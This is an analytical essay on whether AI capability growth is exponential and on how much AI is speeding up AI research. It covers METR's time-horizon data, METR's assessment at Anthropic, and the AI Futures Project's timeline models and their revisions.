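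The estimates differ mainly in what they count. For the lowest estimate, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and the remaining changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6. On these figures, efficiency grew quickly mainly because training runs were also growing.

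Prices give an even wider range. Tadepalli cites annual falls of 9-fold to 900-fold in the price of a fixed level of performance, depending on the benchmark and the score. These figures also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing changes, and larger training runs used to produce models that cost less to operate. They are useful to buyers of AI services, but they greatly overstate algorithmic progress.

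Tadepalli attributes about 46 per cent of the growth in METR's time horizon to better software (range 31 to 71 per cent) and the rest to more computing power for training. For a combined index of benchmarks, the software share is about 52 per cent. If software kept improving at its recent pace but training computing power stopped growing, the time horizon could still grow exponentially, but a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285.

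### Chess ratings and perfect reliability

Progress in chess looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of winning. If a program gains 50 points a year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by about a third each year and tenfold in eight years. Ord regards the odds as the more fundamental quantity and the rating as their logarithm.

Ord's point weakens Thorstad's objection that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, because those gains are exponential when measured by the odds of winning. But it doesn't establish that chess ability grew exponentially, because there may be no fact about which scale is right.

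Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, its time horizon depends on its success rate on one-hour tasks and approaches infinity as that rate approaches 100%.

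| Success on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the horizon by ten, and going from 99.9 to 100 per cent makes it infinite.

A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite. Ord notes that it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A forecaster could therefore fit a hyperbola to the time horizon, correctly predict when it will become infinite, and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would shorten generation times much, because it measures the length of tasks rather than the speed of the work.

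Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, and it can turn super-exponential growth into something slower. It doesn't remove a singularity, because when a quantity reaches infinity, its logarithm does too. Ord concludes that the condition for super-exponential growth depends on the measure, but the condition for a singularity is the same across a wide range of measures. The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks completed.

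### Saturated tests and S-curves

Most benchmarks have a maximum score. For example, FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5 per cent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. The score rose almost twentyfold in 14 months, but it can rise by only another 2.4 points, however capable later models are.

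Because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, doubling a model's odds of solving a problem raises its score from 33 to 50 per cent in the middle of the scale, but only from 97.6 to 98.8 per cent near the top. If the odds grew at a steady rate, the score would rise slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Someone who looked only at the percentages might mistake these effects of the test for an explosion and then a plateau in capability. When scores approach the ceiling, researchers usually write a harder test, on which scores start near zero again.

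Real quantities also follow S-curves when they run into physical or economic limits. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the quantity has reached. It has fallen by 1 per cent when the quantity is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, and by half when the quantity is at half.

Suppose an exponential and a logistic curve both start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate, but the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential has doubled five times and reached 32, the logistic curve is at 31. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect that difference. When the exponential reaches 1,024, the logistic curve is at 506. The gap is then large enough to see, but the logistic curve can only double about once more before growth stops.

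METR says it didn't fit a logistic curve to the time horizon partly because growth hasn't visibly slowed, and when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sensible reason to describe past growth with an exponential, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away. Steady growth shows at most that the horizon is probably still well below half of any ceiling, so there could be anywhere from one or two to fifty doublings left.

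### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR's original tasks and the problems in FrontierMath have answers that a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A plausible cause is that reinforcement learning works well when a program can mark each attempt, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to use for something like choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes years to become clear. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can score, so their measurements would tend to cover the abilities that are improving fastest.

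METR's own results support this to some extent. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models tried to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

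Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate the length of real work tasks that models can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google on real work with time horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, the benchmarks implied a horizon of almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

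One reply is that capabilities can differ in level while growing at the same rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, with horizons at very different levels. METR (2026) put the horizon for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below the one for software. If both horizons double every four months, a 40-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 21 months, a 100-fold gap to about 27 months, and Naam's 33-fold gap to about 20 months. A constant delay would move a predicted date without changing the growth law.

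Kapoor and colleagues, however, say that the gap is growing. So does Naam, who found that OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks implied. If that continued, open-ended ability would have a longer doubling time, or might not be growing exponentially at all. But this evidence covers four months at one company, and staff may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. The benchmark-based figure of 27 hours is also an extrapolation, well beyond the 16 hours that METR's suite could measure reliably.

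Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a quarter of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect model would complete only 75 per cent of them, so its measured horizon at an 80 per cent threshold would be zero.

Another reply is that much of the work in AI research can be checked. A researcher can test whether a program runs faster or whether a new training method lowers the error rate, so models could speed up research considerably even if they remained poor at judging philosophy. People would still do the open-ended parts, such as deciding which problems to work on. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. Ord holds a similar view of the limits, and suggests that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that succeeds at tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate its output.

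The objection is convincing about how well AI systems currently do open-ended work, but there is still only limited evidence that they are also improving more slowly at it.

### Which exponentials survive a change of measure

The case for exponential growth is strongest for training computing power. It has grown exponentially when measured in operations, and no equally natural unit makes that growth linear. Algorithmic efficiency has also grown exponentially in the same unit, but the rate depends heavily on how efficiency is defined, and much of the growth might disappear if training runs stopped getting larger.

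The exponential trend in METR's time horizon is similar for 50 and 80 per cent success, for different treatments of the human timings and for several other kinds of task. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, still consider it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. However, the same progress is linear when measured by the underlying ability score instead of human working time.

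The length of the checkable tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and at a higher rate since about 2024. The claim that intelligence has grown exponentially has no definite meaning until someone specifies a unit. For open-ended work, nobody yet has a data series long enough to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

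## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Public benchmarks measure how fast released models have improved, but not how much AI contributed to the improvement. AI companies have more information because they test their models before release and know how their researchers work. The best evidence that AI is increasingly speeding up AI research therefore comes from inside the companies, and outsiders have seen only part of it.

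### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

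The data included scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could also see when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. That date matters more than the release date for studying the loop, because it is when a model can start helping to build its successor. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

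Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This would be a large change, but it is well short of an intelligence explosion. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

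| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 per cent interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so an analysis that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.

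METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

The claim that progress has sped up is still fairly convincing, because METR also relied on evidence other than benchmarks, but the claim that it sped up by a factor of two is much less certain.

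### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share grew afterwards.

If the pace of progress has doubled and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 with METR's lower figure of 1.3 for the overall pace, and about 2.1 with its upper figure of 3.

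Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems couldn't yet, by themselves, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". So METR mostly observed AI helping people do research.

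### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say where a redaction affected its findings. The information it says it couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

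Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic of the benchmark estimate, but not the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. They also can't estimate r, because estimates of algorithmic progress provide only half of what that calculation needs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That could be the assessment's most important finding for predicting a date, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

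Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Even the unredacted evidence might not settle the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures are reassuring, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

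### Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since.

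In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

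METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. She may be right, but METR compared the current pace with an earlier period that included a slow stretch. Using the fastest earlier rate,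 as Anthropic's policy does, would make the multiple smaller.

### What the companies count

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic measures the first on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" work on this scale when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

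The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The sharp rise since February is probably real, but the exact percentage is less reliable because Anthropic used its own AI to judge how much work its AI had done.

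OpenAI reported in the same month that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units, and not what they achieve. If an agent started taking two hours over a job it used to finish in one, the figure would rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

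Anthropic's percentage measures who does the work, and OpenAI's ratio measures one part of research effort. Neither measures r, which compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Both figures could rise next year even if efficiency barely improved.

They don't imply a particular speed-up either. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, and that Claude doesn't help with anything else. If no task can replace another, research goes 1.35 times as fast. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, as in Tadepalli's model, it could go about 2.2 times as fast. In reality, Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, and people still have to supervise the work it leads.

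### From lines of code to research

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR staff note that some colleagues disagree with, tries to estimate how much this increases research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, a researcher's total output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

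The estimate hardly depends on the elasticity, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. If code were a poor replacement for other work, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so producing eight times as much code would have required an enormous gain in coding speed. That gain would have freed a lot of time for other work.

Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write more lines for the same function, or researchers may ask for tools they would never have bothered to write themselves. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. With that correction, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

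Computing power limits research too. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. On this formula, if researchers get 2.83 times as much done, research speeds up by a factor of 1.77. They would need to get about 3.5 times as much done to double the pace.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result and gets a higher number. Capability progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half before and only algorithms sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three. She also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so labour must rise by the square of that range, to between four and nine times its earlier level. The faster pace has also used up easy ideas sooner, so she guesses the current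 figure is about ten.

Anthropic's staff put it at twelve in informal polls, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave the result very little weight. In the METR experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower, so people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up. The experiment used early-2025 models and people new to them, however, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are wrong.

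### Reasons for doubt

The trend could partly reflect one unusually good model. Claude Mythos began a new family of models above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, someone could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The later internal models make that explanation hard to defend, but there could have been both a jump and a faster pace afterward. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. If this quick analysis is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate.

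AI systems are also still poor at some research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports November figures from OpenAI, whose agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). In shadow evaluations in 2026, AI systems wrote their own versions of research papers, and the original papers' authors rejected the AI versions. This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers on whole projects. It is weaker evidence on whether AI speeds up research, because a system that can't write an acceptable paper could still save researchers weeks of programming.

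The technologist Ramez Naam was sceptical in September, six weeks before METR published. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) as arguing that an explosion isn't imminent. Naam's separate comparison of benchmarks with real work supports this view. If models can reliably finish only short pieces of real work, doubling their progress on well-specified tasks may do much less for research as a whole.

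### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the other direction. His main argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) is an analogy with mathematics. In a few years, AI systems went from struggling with school mathematics to solving famous open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They did this without showing much ability to ask deep questions or invent new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model.

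He adds that many advances in AI combine existing ideas. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared in 2017, but the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people knew enough to invent it two years earlier. A persistent system that knows every neighbouring field might find such combinations quickly.

One reader who uses AI at work every day objected that nothing like this was happening there. Patel concedes most of the point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and that general office work isn't close to automation. But he claims that narrow skill at AI research would be enough, because better training methods improve models across many fields at once. This is a good answer to Naam's evidence about ordinary work, but not to the evidence from inside AI companies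 that OpenAI's agents still fail most of the harder coding tasks.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that a system can improve any score it is given, but that people have to do the hard part, which is turning a vague aim into a score the system can't game. Patel replies that pretraining already has a good score, which is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He suggests others, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

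Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary data. Patel and a Princeton student compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering and synthesizing text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects.

That result supports Patel's case by suggesting that AI systems could do the work, but it also weakens the case because small experiments are a poor guide to which data will help a large model. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while checking a new dataset may take a large training run. So AI research may be as checkable as mathematics and still progress much more slowly, because each check uses scarce computing power.

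Naam and Patel could both be right about the present, because AI can substantially speed up the checkable parts of research while doing badly at most jobs. They disagree about whether speeding up those parts is enough to keep the acceleration going.

### One increase or a continuing loop

A one-time improvement can double the pace by raising the constant k in the growth equation while the exponent p stays at 1. In a loop that keeps raising the growth rate, p is above 1. METR's estimate compares the average pace in two periods, so it can't distinguish these cases by itself.

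Cotra stresses that, under Jones's equation, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, because faster progress makes the remaining ideas harder to find sooner. To keep the doubled pace, effort has to grow twice as fast as before. Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so AI would have to contribute more and more.

The table gives an invented example in which software efficiency used to triple every year, β is 1, and the pace has just doubled. Each figure is a multiple of the old pace.

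| What happens next | Now | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives no further boost | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| AI's contribution grows just enough to hold the pace | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A loop with p at 1.2 takes over | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

After six months, two of the three results still fall inside METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the third is just outside it. After a year, they are much easier to tell apart. But if β is 0.5, the boost fades more slowly, and after a year progress is still 1.4 times as fast as before.

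Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year, which is some evidence against a single boost that is wearing off. AI's contribution also seems to be growing. Kwa puts code output per person at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. But ideas could be getting harder to find just as quickly, which would hold the pace steady. Cotra and others have pointed to much earlier dates by assuming that the acceleration compounds, but the public data don't yet show that it does.

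### Measurements that would separate them

The simplest test is to repeat METR's estimate every six months. An index that rose at a faster but constant rate would suggest a lasting but stable acceleration, while a rate that kept rising would suggest a loop. Evaluators would need to include internal models, date them from when staff could first use them, and choose the method in advance, since different methods now give results from 1.1 to 2.9. They would also need harder benchmarks, because Anthropic's are increasingly saturated.

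Even accelerating progress on the index could come from the choice of scale. Evaluators could check it against the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance and the time each training round takes. If AI is driving a feedback loop, algorithms should improve faster and faster, even when a company's spending on experiments isn't growing any faster.

Records of researchers' hours, agents' work and experimental computing power would also make it possible to estimate r. The recent jump in effort at Anthropic could help separate λ from β, because a sudden jump shows how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and the months afterwards show how fast the response fades. Anthropic probably already has much of the necessary data, including the estimates of algorithmic progress that it redacted.

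Results from other companies would help rule out explanations specific to Anthropic, such as one successful model family or a slow earlier period. In a second report in November, OpenAI included its own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations ongoing access to its internal data, so they could repeat the measurements. The hardest test would come if growth in computing power slowed. If progress still kept accelerating, better software would be the most likely cause.

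## How do current forecasting models arrive at a date?

Forecasters have had to choose dates without most of those measurements. The AI Futures Project, whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and forecaster Eli Lifland, is the easiest to follow because it publishes its model, parameter values and reasons for each change. Its predicted dates moved at least two years later during 2025 and have moved earlier again in 2026.

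### AI 2027 and its curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI systems take over all coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but many people took the title as a firm prediction. The authors' medians were later than 2027 because they gave a good deal of probability to much later dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

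Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a separate model to support the scenario. It forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolated one of METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI model completes 80 per cent of the time. That horizon was 15 minutes, and they judged that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the horizon a superhuman coder would need at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland set it at ten years.

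They also put about 45 per cent of the weight on a curve where each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, which corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.15. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach each threshold, at 2,000 working hours per year and without counting any help from AI with the research.

| | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
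| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

Changing the curve while keeping Lifland's threshold moves the date by three years, whereas changing the threshold on the super-exponential curve moves it by eight months.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The shrinking doubling times add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after that time whatever its starting length. Even an AI system with a horizon of a nanosecond would pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. titotal found little justification for the figure of 10 per cent, and the forecasters hadn't allowed for any uncertainty in it.

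The model then assumed that better AI speeds up research, which made even the curve labelled "exponential" super-exponential. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that research had sped up by more than 60 per cent since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3 to 30 per cent.

titotal also fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They fit almost equally well, but on one the horizon is infinite by 2030 and on the other it is a few months. Six curves that arguably fit the data gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to 2035, and on one of them it never arrived.

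### What the forecasters conceded and defended

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces the implausible result for 2022 to a bug, which had brought the median forward by nine months. The median with Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

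But the group defended super-exponential growth and said it should have given the idea more weight. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group also argues that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI system that can do a thousand-year task should need relatively little extra ability to do a two-thousand-year one.

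It also answered the nanosecond example well. Doublings should get easier as AI systems become more capable, not as time passes, so a forecaster who starts from a much lower horizon should also start with a longer doubling time.

These arguments make it plausible that growth in the horizon will eventually become super-exponential, but they are much weaker evidence of when that will start or how strong the effect will be. The group admits that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland tried to estimate the strength by comparing how hard different jumps in task length seemed. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes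 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at a ratio of 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7. Lifland says this isn't strong evidence, but there is hardly any other evidence of the effect's strength.

### Effective compute and the automated coder

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder is a system good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

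The forecasters first estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute. They then judge what horizon an automated coder would need and calculate the effective compute required to reach it. Next they project the company's computing power and staff, and simulate its research. As AI systems take over more of the coding, the company runs experiments faster and software efficiency improves sooner. That raises effective compute, so AI systems can do still more of the coding. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the required level. The forecasters repeat the simulation with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

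After that, the model tracks research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. An AI system that can do all the coding and matches the best human researcher's taste is a superhuman AI researcher. Progress then accelerates without more computing power only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median values, taste improves slightly too slowly, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38 per cent of the simulations, however, the doublings get shorter. So the model could give a median date for the automation of coding while leaving open whether a software intelligence explosion would follow.

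With every parameter at Lifland's median, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, as though β were zero. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and counting computing power for experiments, each added about a year. Updated parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend, added the remaining year. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

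Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 has a similar feedback loop. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI systems take over more of them as effective compute rises. The two models differ mainly in how they set the level of capability AI must reach. Davidson started from the computing power needed to train a system like the human brain, and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate a fifth of them. The AI Futures Project uses trends in what AI systems can already do. This seems better, since today's models provide more direct evidence than a comparison with the brain, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough. Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040 for human-level AI. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for the faster growth in computing power and algorithms since then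 moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Revisions during 2026

The group has since revised its forecasts three times, in April (Kokotajlo and colleagues), August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) and November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
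| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | New model |
| April | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Coding speed-ups and revenue added as evidence |
| November | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: probably some time in 2027 | METR's estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic |

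The dates for the automated coder are medians. The last row is for a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone because such a system must also be an automated coder. The change in November was therefore larger than it looks. Lifland's date for the automated coder had been January 2030, so his forecast moved by at least two years in under three months.

These dates combine the model's results with the forecaster's judgment. In December 2025, Lifland moved his model's median later by about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of data. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies slow development, even a correct model could give the wrong dates.

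The April revision combined measurement and judgement. METR's new data suggested that the horizon was doubling faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace.

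### Extrapolating the excess speed-up

By August, the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder, the excess speed-up, grows exponentially. If uplift is u₀ today, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of u*, and the excess doubles every T months, the wait is

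t = T × log₂[(u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)]

Suppose AI makes engineers 1.7 times as fast today, and a forecaster wants to know when they will be 5 times as fast. The gain over their unassisted speed has to rise from 0.7 to 4, which takes about 2.5 doublings. That is 10 months if the gain doubles every four months, and 20 months if it doubles every eight.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The table changes one of these values at a time and starts from the publication date in mid-August 2026.

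| Assumption | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

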